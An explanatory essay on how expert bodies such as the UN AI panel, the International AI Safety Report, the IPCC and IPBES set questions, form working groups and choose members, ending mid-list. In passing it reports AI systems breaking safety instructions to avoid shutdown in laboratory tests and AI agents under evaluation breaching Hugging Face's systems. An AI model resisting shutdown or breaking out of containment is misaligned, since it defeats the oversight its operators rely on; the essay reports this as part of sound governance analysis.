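# How expert groups review the evidence on AI between full meetings of international assessment bodies

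## The bodies that assess AI and what they may do between full meetings

An international assessment body is a group of experts whom governments ask to read the research on a disputed subject and set out what it supports. Its main product is an assessment report, which weighs existing studies and contains no new research. Two such efforts now cover artificial intelligence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) is a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The British government commissioned the other, the International AI Safety Report, in 2023. Both have forerunners in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which dates from 1988, and the biodiversity platform IPBES, which dates from 2012.

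The model for these bodies is older than climate policy. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a UN committee on atomic radiation that the General Assembly set up in 1955. That committee evaluates sources of radiation and their effects, and leaves safety standards to other agencies. Later bodies kept this split between assessing and regulating. For AI, the General Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning they should inform policymakers without telling them which policy to make.

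The full membership of an assessment body meets for only a few days at a time. In the months between meetings, small groups do most of the reading, drafting and checking. What they may do depends on who gave them the job.

### Who does what

The same handful of roles recurs from body to body, though not every body has all of them.

- The **full meeting**, or plenary, is a session of the whole body.
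- The **bureau** consists of the elected officers, chairs and vice-chairs, who run the body between full meetings.
- A **working group** is a smaller set of experts who prepare one part of the assessment.
- The **secretariat** is the permanent staff, who handle logistics, money and communication.
- A **technical support unit** is a paid team of scientific and editorial staff attached to one working group. The UN panel lists no unit of that name. The nearest thing in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 is a team of three from the United Nations University, who help with editing and drafting and answer to the panel on substance.

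The word "plenary" refers to quite different people in different bodies. At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary consists of governments. According to Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), those governments decide the rules of procedure, which cover conflicts of interest, the preparation and approval of reports, and the experts' roles. The bureau administers the rules. At the IPCC, 195 governments also approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line.

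At the UN panel the plenary consists of the experts. When the members wrote in July of a three-day "plenary meeting", they meant a meeting of themselves. (The resolution that created the panel contains yet another plenary, that of the General Assembly, where the panel's co-chairs go to report on progress. The panel has no seat in it.)

Groups that work between sessions get their authority from the full meeting. An IPCC working group drafts under rules that governments agreed, and only the governments can change how its drafts are approved, when they next meet. At the UN panel, the 40 members who do the drafting would also be the ones to give permission, so they can agree on a video call to write about something that happened last month. They held more than 60 virtual meetings in the three months or so before their July report, which the IPCC's 195 governments probably could not do.

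The faster process gives governments less reason to stand behind a text, because they had no part in it. Velasco and colleagues credit line-by-line approval with securing political buy-in at the IPCC, but they also say it slows the work and brings political negotiation into scientific summaries. Oweke treats this as the central dilemma for any such body, because too much government involvement damages its scientific credibility, while complete isolation makes its findings irrelevant to policymakers. The UN panel is much closer to such isolation than the IPCC is.

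### What the General Assembly allowed the UN panel to do

The panel's powers come from resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025. It provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years and commit to take a substantial part in "meeting, drafting and reviewing". Their job is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI.

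The panel must publish one summary report a year, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". A thematic brief is a short report on a single issue. The resolution's wording leaves some doubt about whether the briefs must be part of the annual report or may appear separately. Panel members wrote in July that the resolution provides for briefs in addition to the annual report, and they released the first one on 21 September 2026, with an announcement titled *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). If briefs could appear only in the annual report, a working group that finished one in October would have had to wait until the following year to publish it.

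The Assembly left the panel's internal organisation almost entirely open. The panel may set up working groups "as needed" without outside approval, and there is no limit on their number, size or subject. It may also consult external experts informally.

The panel must report to governments in two ways. Up to twice a year, it updates the General Assembly in an "interactive dialogue" at which the co-chairs hear members' views. It also presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties that the same resolution created.

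Governments can comment, but a week after the July report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that it was unclear whether states would also filter the panel's output, as they do at the IPCC. Under the resolution, governments seem unable to change the panel's findings, since they have no vote on them. The UN panel's *FAQ* describes the findings as "not subject to UN review or approval".

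Governments do have one indirect way to influence the panel. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly may decide whether the panel's mandate continues when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation that led to the panel. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) puts that review in September 2027. Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington gives the members' terms as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Governments can therefore reopen the mandate about 17 months before the first members are due to leave, which gives the panel some reason to keep governments content.

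The panel may not deal with military AI, which is the only firm limit on its subject matter. Its members left military applications and autonomous weapons out of the July report. They also read the limit as excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military domain. The report did cover misuse by non-state actors, as an area where the panel could not yet draw confident conclusions. A working group on biological risk will have to keep deciding what counts as military, because much of the underlying science is the same for military and non-military misuse.

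### The panel's officers and its dates so far

The resolution provides for two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. On 21 September 2026 the UN panel's *Panel Members* page still listed two co-chairs and no vice-chairs, so the bureau of the forty-member panel appears to consist of two people, both of whom have other jobs.

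The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in person in Madrid in April. It released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The panel had promised an "inaugural annual report" for the Dialogue in its *FAQ*, but in its press release for the launch it said its first comprehensive report would come in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). A preliminary report seems reasonable from a group that had existed for about four months. The next annual report is meant to inform the second Dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, so the panel's first annual cycle will last about ten months.

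### The International AI Safety Report

The other main assessment has no full meeting. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the project and announced it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page. An interim version followed in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with short Key Updates between editions. A panel with members from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN advises the chair.

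The chair receives advice but "has ultimate responsibility" for the report, according to the disclaimer in the interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The writers can take on a new topic without anyone having to convene governments, or even forty experts. This makes the process quick, but readers have to place a good deal of trust in one person.

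The project behind the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) started with written principles and procedures, set out on 1 February 2024, three months before the interim version. Under these rules, the process should be open and publicly known, subject to government confidentiality and security classification. The writers should acknowledge where experts disagree, and may note dissenting views if efforts to reach consensus fail. The UK government said the principles were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC.

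Bengio now chairs one of the two AI assessments and co-chairs the other, which is a fairly strong form of overlap. Before the UN panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued for running an independent report alongside a UN process with some coordination between them, perhaps through shared advisers, experts or staff. It warned that too much entanglement could slow or compromise the independent report and make the UN process less inclusive.

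The overlap extends to the text of the reports. One of the main ideas in the UN panel's July report is the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on thin evidence or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. The panel cites the 2026 edition of the Safety Report for this idea. That is not improper, but agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that reached their conclusions separately.

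What comes after the February 2026 edition is less settled. Carnegie suggested in 2024 that the UK-led process might have to continue until other processes were established, and the UN panel has now been established, at least formally. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), a summary of a conference session on 20 February, Bengio pledged continued support for such reporting, but that pledge does not set a date for a third edition or commission one.

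### How long a cycle lasts, and how far the evidence moves

| Body | Who sits in the full meeting | Length of a cycle | Where the rules of procedure come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | 40 experts | One year | Left to the panel |
| International AI Safety Report | No full meeting; the chair decides, with advisers | About a year between the first two full editions | Procedures the UK government published in February 2024 |
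| IPBES | Member governments | About three years | Member governments |
| IPCC | Member governments | Six to seven years | Member governments |

The figures for IPBES and the IPCC come from Oweke, who adds that the long cycles, though infamous, leave time for extensive review of drafts. The AI bodies have given up most of that time because AI changes quickly.

For example, the UN panel's *Preliminary Report* of 1 July 2026 took its main illustration of AI systems breaking safety instructions from the laboratory, where systems had done so to avoid being shut down. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Bengio said that the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory" when the panel released its brief on the incident on 21 September, 82 days after the July report.

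The July report warned of accumulating evidence that agents were violating instructions, and the new case fits that warning. But an official who read the report in late September would have found a description of laboratory behaviour where, by then, it should have described a real break-in.

Figures also go out of date. The July report includes one study's estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over *T* months. At the slow end of the estimate, a figure that is correct at the start of a one-year cycle is too low by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, by the end. At the fast end, the factor is 8. Even at the slow rate, the factor is about 35 over a three-year IPBES cycle and more than a thousand over six years. The trend can't be relied on to last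 six years, but an IPCC timetable would be useless here even if it ended much sooner. Even a one-year timetable is uncomfortably slow, which is why the power to publish between annual reports matters so much.

### The rules the panel has to write for itself

The panel may publish at any time, but the resolution has no provision on who decides that a text is ready, how the panel approves a report or a brief, or voting or quorum.

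Oweke blames this gap on the negotiations, in which governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles and adopted a vague text out of political expediency. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so the account is well informed but comes from one side. The bloc had argued for a limited way for governments to give the panel administrative and governance guidance, which richer countries opposed in any form. As a result, the panel has to invent its procedures while producing its reports. Its members meet mostly online, and most do not know the UN well.

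Oweke goes further than the resolution by assigning the rule-writing to the bureau, meaning the co-chairs and any vice-chairs. The only task the Assembly gave the co-chairs by name is the dialogue with the Assembly itself. The forty members could also claim the rule-writing power for the full meeting. That would probably be wise, since rules written by two members would not oblige the other thirty-eight to follow them.

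The panel does not appear to have published any rules since. Tucker and colleagues complained on 8 July that the preliminary report did not explain how the panel settles its text when members disagree, and asked the panel to publish the threshold that counts as consensus. Neither the panel's *FAQ* nor its September announcement sets out rules of procedure or refers to any. The members may well have unpublished working rules, because they elected two co-chairs on their first day, which takes some agreed way of voting.

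There is a case for keeping the panel's rules loose at the start. Oweke counts the panel's freedom to choose its own methods among its advantages, and a rulebook negotiated by diplomats in 2025 might have ruled out the quick September brief. But even loose rules can be published, and the European Union shows that a legislature can require this without writing the rules itself. *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the EU regulation for the expert panel that serves its AI Act, requires that panel to adopt rules of procedure by simple majority, in agreement with its secretariat, and to review them at least every two years. The rules have to cover voting, "including through silence procedure", in which a text passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. This lets a scattered group approve a document without meeting.

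The UN panel may already work in much the same way. Its September announcement presents the brief's conclusions as findings of "the Panel", without stating whether all forty members, a working group or the co-chairs approved them.

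## Setting the questions and dividing the work among groups

The General Assembly let the UN panel create as many working groups as it likes, but gave it no instructions on how to brief them. An expert body can brief a group with **terms of reference**, a short document that sets the question, the scope, the output, the deadline, the cutoff date for new evidence, and who signs off the result.

The question matters most, and it is easy to write down a topic instead. A group assigned "AI and employment" could write forty accurate pages without helping anyone. If the brief asks "Has AI reduced the hiring of people under 25?", the group can answer yes, no, or that nobody can tell yet. The evidence cut-off also matters, because AI changes so fast that two groups with different cut-offs may describe different generations of systems.

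### Who proposes a question and who approves it

At the IPCC, governments keep control of the questions. They decide by consensus on the scope and outline of each report and on the mandate of each working group, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Background document on institutional arrangements of existing science-policy interfaces* (2023). An executive committee of senior officers can deal with urgent matters between sessions, but only within the programme that governments have agreed.

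IPBES takes requests from its member governments, including those made through biodiversity treaties, and considers suggestions from UN bodies, civil society, indigenous peoples and business. One temporary group of experts then writes a scoping report, and another writes the assessment. According to UNEP, the scoping group includes policymakers to make its proposals more relevant and credible. This is the most careful of these procedures. IPBES has time for it, but the UN panel did not in its first few months.

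At the UN panel, the experts propose and approve the questions. Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June that the panel as a whole chose its working groups, looking for "the most pressing policy-relevant themes" (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatically generated transcript). Governments can make suggestions, and at the same session the European Union proposed nine subjects for thematic briefs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) listed possible briefs in its July report, but only two of its subjects, the environment and children, clearly matched the EU's. The members also wrote that they were ready to take on new tasks "as set by Member States", but they did not explain how a government would set one.

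Oweke describes a dilemma between scientific credibility and political relevance. A reasonable way to handle it is to let governments help choose the questions and leave the answers to the experts, though someone still has to edit the questions. In June, the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, asked what "concrete recommendation" the panel was considering to ensure equitable access to technology. The panel can't answer that question as worded because it isn't allowed to prescribe policy. It could answer a related question, such as which measures have widened access in the countries that tried them.

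### Standing groups by subject

The IPCC has three permanent working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how people and ecosystems can adapt, and Working Group III ways of reducing emissions and removing greenhouse gases from the air. Their subjects partly overlap, so the executive committee is responsible for coordinating them. Working Group III, for example, needs Working Group I's assessment of how much carbon the world can emit and still meet a given climate target.

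A standing group can start quickly because its members and staff are already in place, though the IPCC is slow for other reasons. The disadvantage is that someone has to fit each new subject into a division of work that was set before the subject existed.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended standing groups for AI in April 2025, four months before the Assembly created the panel. They wanted the resolution itself to name four:

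- AI capabilities and risks
- AI impacts
- AI accessibility, meaning the ability of workers and governments to use the technology
- AI and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030

Each group would have 15 to 20 outside experts and meet every two weeks. Its chair would come from a central expert committee and its vice-chair from an institution such as UNESCO, so that the group would keep some knowledge of the process when experts left. Each group would publish a half-yearly report and an update six months later, and the central committee would build the annual report from these. The groups could approve and release preliminary drafts themselves before consulting the committee. Governments would then have fairly recent material to read at most times of the year.

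The four subjects overlap in places. Morse and colleagues put changes in the labour market under impacts and the training of workers under accessibility, so a study of retraining would have been relevant to both groups. They put AI's effect on the climate under impacts, but AI for energy management under development. They did not explicitly assign elections or child safety to any group, though the impacts group would presumably have covered them, along with most other effects on society.

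The UN panel settled on seven groups, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used the same division for the findings in its July report:

1. AI science, advances and trajectories
2. Societal applications: science, health, education and agriculture
3. Economic implications
4. Security, systems and environmental implications
5. Human rights, information and democracy
6. Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
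7. Management, governance and reliability

Narrower groups make it less likely that a subject will be overlooked within a broad remit, but they also create more boundaries to manage. Four groups make six pairs that might overlap, and seven make 21. The groups are also small, since 40 members divided among seven groups average fewer than six per group unless some people serve on more than one.

Bengio told the Assembly how the members tried to manage this. Each member ranked the groups and chose the one where they thought their expertise would be most useful. To avoid "silos or overlap", they agreed unanimously that any member could read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A volunteer facilitator in each group kept it on schedule and raised problems at a weekly meeting of the whole panel, but had no extra say in the discussions. After the Madrid meeting in April, at least one volunteer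 from each group joined an editorial team that took urgent decisions and looked out for neglected tasks.

This design seems sensible for a group whose members didn't know each other and had to work quickly. But open access to drafts only helps members who have time to read them, and most were already attending two or three panel meetings a week. Letting members choose their group puts them on the subjects they know best, but it doesn't ensure that an unpopular subject gets enough people.

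### Temporary groups for a set question

The member governments of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out ozone-depleting substances, meet once a year and can put a question to the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The panel, some of whose experts come from industry, then forms a task force to answer it. The task force typically reports to a smaller meeting of governments in the middle of the following year, which leaves time for them to ask for further analysis before the next annual meeting.

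One such task force prepares an estimate for governments, which must decide every three years how much to pay into the fund that helps developing countries comply with the treaty. The governments ask the panel for the estimate beforehand and list what it should take into account. They need the answer by a deadline to make their decision, and the task force can disband when it has finished.

Overlap is less of a problem here because a set question limits what the group has to read, but gaps are more likely because no task force will look at a subject until governments ask. The annual calendar would also cause long delays for AI. If the UN panel had depended on it, a question about the summer's break-in at Hugging Face would have waited for an autumn meeting, and the answer might have arrived in the middle of 2027.

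The UN panel could adopt the task force model without the accompanying schedule. It could appoint five or six people to answer a set question, then dissolve the group once the full panel has approved its text.

### Groups that an event calls into action

The scientific panel for the European Union's AI Act advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The panel's experts were appointed in June 2026. Under Article 90 of the Act, they can send the Office a "qualified alert" without being asked. The alert is a reasoned warning that a model may pose a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or may belong in the Act's class of models with systemic risk. The Office can then use its powers to investigate.

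Since a special meeting on 9 October, the AI Act scientific panel has supplied questions for the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. The Office asked the companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

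By then, the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in had been out for 18 days, so a legal alert mechanism evidently doesn't guarantee speed. It does lead to a different kind of work, because the EU's experts can help a regulator obtain facts that companies have not published, whereas the UN panel has to synthesise existing evidence.

Events are a poor guide to slow harms. There will be no particular day on which AI damages the careers of young workers or leaves a minority language behind, so a panel that only responded to incidents would probably never study either. The EU's panel is not relying on incidents alone. At their meeting on 23 November, the experts discussed the scope of initial work in five areas:

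- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

The European Commission also invited the panel's members to propose topics for discussion with the AI Office. So within about five months of its appointment, a panel with the power to raise alarms was planning regular work by subject. The UN panel, by contrast, probably needs to keep its seven standing groups for the annual report and reserve some of its members' time for temporary groups.

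### When to start work outside the schedule

The UN panel's power to publish thematic briefs comes with no test for when to use it. Morse and colleagues would have let the expert committee or a council of governments request an unscheduled report, with the final decision on its topic left to the chair of the working group. They gave the chair no criteria either. Four questions would cover most cases:

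1. **Severity.** Could the problem do serious or irreversible harm before the next scheduled report?
2. **New evidence.** Has something appeared that would change a published finding or fill a gap the panel has admitted?
3. **A coming decision.** Will an identifiable government or international meeting decide something before the next report that the answer could affect?
4. **No adequate source elsewhere.** Is there no recent, independent and public account that officials could use instead?

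A group should start if it can answer yes to the second and fourth questions and to at least one of the others. Without new evidence the panel would repeat itself, and if a good account already exists, the panel can recommend that one. Whoever proposes the work should also say what the group will postpone to do it, because the members have other jobs and every brief takes time from the annual report.

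The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI easily meets these criteria. The break-in was new evidence, and any account from the companies involved would have come from parties with a stake in it. On severity, the panel concluded that a local failure of this kind could spread between organisations and across national borders.

The second brief, on how countries can build the capacity to use AI, is a harder case. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel released it just before a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, co-hosted by Barbados and the UN, which is at least close to a coming decision. The case that there was new evidence looks weaker. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, includes among its main points that access to AI does not by itself ensure that a country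 benefits. The panel had written much the same in July, and had cited 2025 reports on closely related subjects from the World Bank and the UN's trade and development body.

However, the brief brings together practical examples from different regions, including national training programmes and shared computing. Developing countries had repeatedly pressed the panel on capacity in June, so a strict test might have blocked a brief that a large share of UN members wanted. That would have been a real loss, and a panel whose mandate depends on governments could reasonably make an exception, provided it tells readers that the brief mainly gathers existing findings.

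### Sample terms of reference: AI and jobs

Jobs are a good subject for a temporary group, because members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in July that current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects. They cited American research that found relative falls in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish research that found effects close to zero on hours, wages or hiring. Both results may be right, since a fall among young workers in certain occupations can disappear in a broader average. The members also warned that most of the evidence comes from rich countries and that some companies exaggerate the role of AI when they announce layoffs.

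Terms of reference for such a group might read:

> The group will answer one question: has the use of AI reduced the hiring of workers under 25 in the occupations most exposed to it, and if so, where and by how much? It will explain why American and Danish studies differ. It will also look for evidence from low- and middle-income countries and say so if it finds none. It will not forecast economic growth or total employment, rely on companies' own explanations for layoffs, or recommend policies. It will produce a brief of at most twelve pages, with a list of the studies it used and its confidence in each finding. It will not use evidence published after 15 January 2027 unless it would reverse a finding. The group will send a draft to the whole panel by 15 February and a final text by 31 March, in time for the Global Dialogue in May. The economics group will lead, and the AI science group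 will check how each study measures exposure to AI. The full panel will approve the brief, and the co-chairs may then correct only errors of fact.

The exclusions will probably cause the most argument. Somebody will want the growth forecasts back in, but a short brief should leave them out because the forecasts collected in the July report differ by an order of magnitude.

### How bad scoping reveals itself

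The first symptom is a topic that no group is responsible for. In the June session, Ressa told delegates that intergenerational questions were "not necessarily specifically picked up" on their own in the report. Bengio said that the report dealt only very briefly with AI systems that design their own successors, and that the subject deserved more. The AI supply chain, which runs from mining through data annotation to the disposal of hardware, is a similar case. The groups on economics, the environment and human rights could each claim part of it, and it appears in none of the seven titles. In July the panel listed it among the areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Thin research may fully explain this, but the division of work can't have helped. Before drafting starts, the editorial team could assign each topic that governments have raised to one group or openly exclude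 it.

Another symptom is that different drafters handle the same evidence differently. The July report's economics chapter says that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that had not existed in 1940. The executive summary says that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new" and doesn't mention the United States. These are presumably the same finding, but an official who reads only the summary will take an American figure for a global one.

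Repetition is weaker evidence of bad scoping. Three chapters of the July report discuss AI agents, one as a technical trend, one as a security threat and one as a problem for oversight. That is reasonable as long as one group is responsible for the facts that all three use. Several studies also appear two or three times in the reference list under different numbers. Hurried editing is at least as likely a cause as groups working in isolation, because one paragraph on AI companions cites the same preprint under two numbers.

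Unexplained priorities are the easiest sign of a problem for outsiders to spot. The panel's July list of possible briefs included the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, as well as sectors such as courts and financial markets. The list was explicitly open-ended and gave no order or criteria. Both briefs published by late November were on other subjects. The reason for the brief on the break-in is obvious, but outsiders can only guess why the panel then covered capacity-building before child safety, which both the panel and the EU had named as a subject for a brief.

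## Choosing the members of a working group

The IPCC and IPBES settle their questions before they choose the people to answer them. Governments agreed the outlines of the IPCC's next three working group reports in February 2025, and the IPCC announced the authors that August. The UN panel's members, by contrast, picked their seven subjects after the General Assembly appointed all 40 of them in February 2026, so nobody could recruit with those subjects in mind.

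Two selections therefore determine who sits in a UN working group. Outsiders chose the 40 members, who then sorted themselves into groups by preference. If the first selection brought in too few economists, the second can't add more. Either way, the steps are much the same: somebody lists the expertise needed, invites candidates, screens them, balances the list, appoints people and later replaces those who leave.

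### Listing the expertise and inviting candidates

A body can list the fields that interest it or the gaps it needs to fill. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* listed fields, inviting experts in AI itself, in applications such as health and agriculture, and in "related fields" such as ethics, public policy and the effects of AI on the economy. Listing fields makes sense for a body with no members yet, but almost anyone who works on AI could fit this list, and the UN did not say how many people it wanted from each field.

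The Montreal Protocol's technology panel publishes a matrix comparing the expertise its members have with the expertise it still needs, and governments consult this matrix before they nominate anyone. If it shows plenty of refrigeration engineers and nobody who understands medical inhalers, a government knows to look for an inhaler expert. The UN panel on AI now has members, so it could compare their expertise with the work ahead in the same way.

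The next choice is who may nominate candidates. The UN let anyone apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025, with an online form and a CV of up to three pages, both in English. Although the post is unpaid, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

At the IPCC, governments and accredited observer organisations nominate candidates. In Britain, one official in the energy department handles nominations, according to the UK government's *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report AR7 details and how to apply* (2025). At IPBES, candidates submit their own applications, but a government or organisation must then confirm them. IPBES's *Review of the nomination and selection processes* (2022) reports that 1,447 of the 7,517 applications since the platform began (19%) went no further because no sponsor confirmed them. Some of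 these were probably weak, but a very good scientist can also be excluded because a ministry doesn't respond.

An open call reaches people whom ministries do not know or do not like. It also gives the selectors much more to read, and governments may feel less attached to the result.

### Screening the candidates

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced his list of 40 on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. This was 96 days after the call closed, which works out to about 27 applications a day, counting weekends. In the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office.

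Guterres called the review independent, and it may have been independent of governments, but staff from the same three bodies now serve in the panel's secretariat. According to Oweke, governments had wanted to limit the UN to administrative support, partly because its agencies compete with one another for mandates on AI. UN agencies still screened the candidates, because the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a list and did not set up a committee to help draw it up.

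At the IPCC, a bureau of 34 scientists elected by governments chooses the members of a working group. At IPBES, a standing group of scientists called the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel does this. Scientists are better placed than agency staff to judge a candidate's ability separately from their fame, though they can also favour their own networks. The International AI Safety Report relies most on scientific judgement. Governments nominate its advisory panel, but the chair picks the writers. This method is the quickest of the three and depends the most on one person's contacts.

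### Balancing the list

The UN panel has 19 women and 21 men. The UN General Assembly allowed at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation and excluded UN employees. The 40 members hold 37 nationalities between them, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

The European Commission (2025) required the EU's AI Act panel to include at least one expert and no more than three from each member state. The UN can't give every country a seat on its own AI panel, which has 40 places for 193 member states.

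Selectors can do more about balance when they have more candidates to choose from. IPBES had chosen about a quarter of its nominees by 2022. Western Europe and its associated countries, a UN grouping that includes the United States, supplied 39% of the nominees and 38% of the experts chosen. Women were 37% of the nominees and 39% of those chosen. The selectors had barely changed the mix, so the nominators had largely decided it. The UN took about one applicant in 65, which left it far more room to get close to parity.

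The IPCC selected 664 authors and review editors from 3,771 nominees for its seventh assessment, or about one in six. Of those selected, 46% are women and 51% come from developing countries and economies in transition, up from 33% and 44% in the sixth assessment.

Nationality is only a rough guide to what people know about a place. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) reports that 42% of the new IPCC authors work at institutions in the global south. That is a record, but well below the 51% counted by nationality, though the two figures may group countries differently. On the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, eight members come from African countries, but four of them hold university posts in Europe or North America, according to the panel's published biographies. Scientists abroad often keep close ties with home,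 and one of the four co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. Even so, a group that needs to know how clinics in Ouagadougou use AI should check whether any candidate has visited one recently.

Disciplines get less attention, perhaps because they are harder to count. IPBES admitted in its 2022 review that it had not systematically recorded them. The UN panel gives exact figures for gender but only a general description of its members' fields. Most of its 40 members are computer scientists. The biographies also identify two physicists, but only one economist, one philosopher, one journalist, one person who trained as a physician and one specialist in children's rights. None mentions legal training, although Ressa told the Assembly in June that there were lawyers on the panel. Short biographies can leave out a second field, so this count is rough.

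### Appointing the members

The General Assembly voted on 12 February 2026, eight days after the list came out. The United States asked for a recorded vote, which was 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

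The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the American delegate also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The United States objected to the panel's existence and would probably have voted no anyway, but the complaint has some basis. The UN panel's *FAQ* gives the criteria and the totals, but no shortlist, scores, or count of how many members governments had nominated.

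Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about one member, whom Russia had nominated and who, according to the Ukrainian delegate, helps manage a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not vote against that member without voting against the other 39, and it abstained. A single vote is frustrating for a country in that position, but it protects the balance of the list. Each deletion would have changed the mix of countries, genders and fields, and governments would then have bargained over the replacements.

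The IPCC's bureau makes the final choice of authors, without such a vote. The authors avoid a public dispute over their selection, but they can't claim the support of 117 governments.

Both routes take months. The UN took 140 days from opening its call to the appointment, and the IPCC took 160 days from when Britain advertised for candidates. That is too slow for staffing a temporary group on a new AI incident, so the group has to be drawn from people already appointed, with help from outsiders whom the panel can consult without a formal process.

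### Replacing members and filling gaps

The Assembly made no provision for a member who resigns, dies or stops turning up. Presumably the Secretary-General would have to propose a replacement for the Assembly to appoint, which could take months. Losing one member's work would seriously weaken a working group of six.

If an IPBES author team lacks a field, a region or enough women, its chairs can look for suitable people, and a government or organisation nominates them afterwards. The 2022 review counted 334 experts who had joined this way, in addition to 1,480 from the normal calls. (IPBES gives this as 23% of all its experts, but 334 out of 1,814 is 18%.) So even a slow and careful selection left many gaps. Each assessment also has a management committee, whose jobs include dealing with what the IPBES guide calls "non-performing authors".

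The UN panel could lose all its members at once, because all 40 terms end on 11 February 2029 and the resolution has no rule on reappointment. The IPCC deliberately mixes new and experienced authors, and 53% of its sixth-assessment authors were new. If the UN appointed 40 new members in 2029, they would have to learn the job from the start, including how to work with one another. Governments could avoid replacing everyone at once in later years by giving half of the next group a shorter first term.

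### Whether governments should nominate the experts

| Body | Who puts names forward | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Anyone, through an open call; governments may also nominate | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints it |
| IPCC | Governments and observer organisations | The bureau |
| IPBES | Governments, and organisations for up to 20% of those chosen | The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel |
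| International AI Safety Report | Governments and international bodies, for the advisers only | The chair, for the writers |
| Ozone technology panel | Governments, guided by the matrix | Governments appoint the senior members; committee co-chairs appoint the rest |

One argument for letting governments nominate members is that officials are more likely to use a report if they helped choose its authors. Ministries also know of experts who have never published in an English-language journal, and hold data that a nominee may be able to obtain.

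The argument against nomination by governments is that it allows political control, since a government can leave out its critics. Under the IPBES rules, experts nominated by organisations "should not exceed twenty per cent" of those selected, which limits the places open to scientists whose governments will not nominate them. The IPCC also lets observer organisations nominate such scientists, but sets no fixed limit.

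In the UN negotiations, developing countries wanted more say for governments. In March, the Group of 77 (2025) asked for a plenary of governments and a bureau elected by member states. It wanted the scientists in the working groups to be independent and chosen on merit, and did not ask for governments to pick them. According to *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger* in Tech Policy Press, Iran went further and said that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". The article's contributor thought this would undermine the panel's independence. By Oweke's account, richer countries opposed any government influence.

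The drafts went back and forth between these positions for six months:

- **February 2025.** The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed open nominations under a selection committee, which the Group of 77 rejected.
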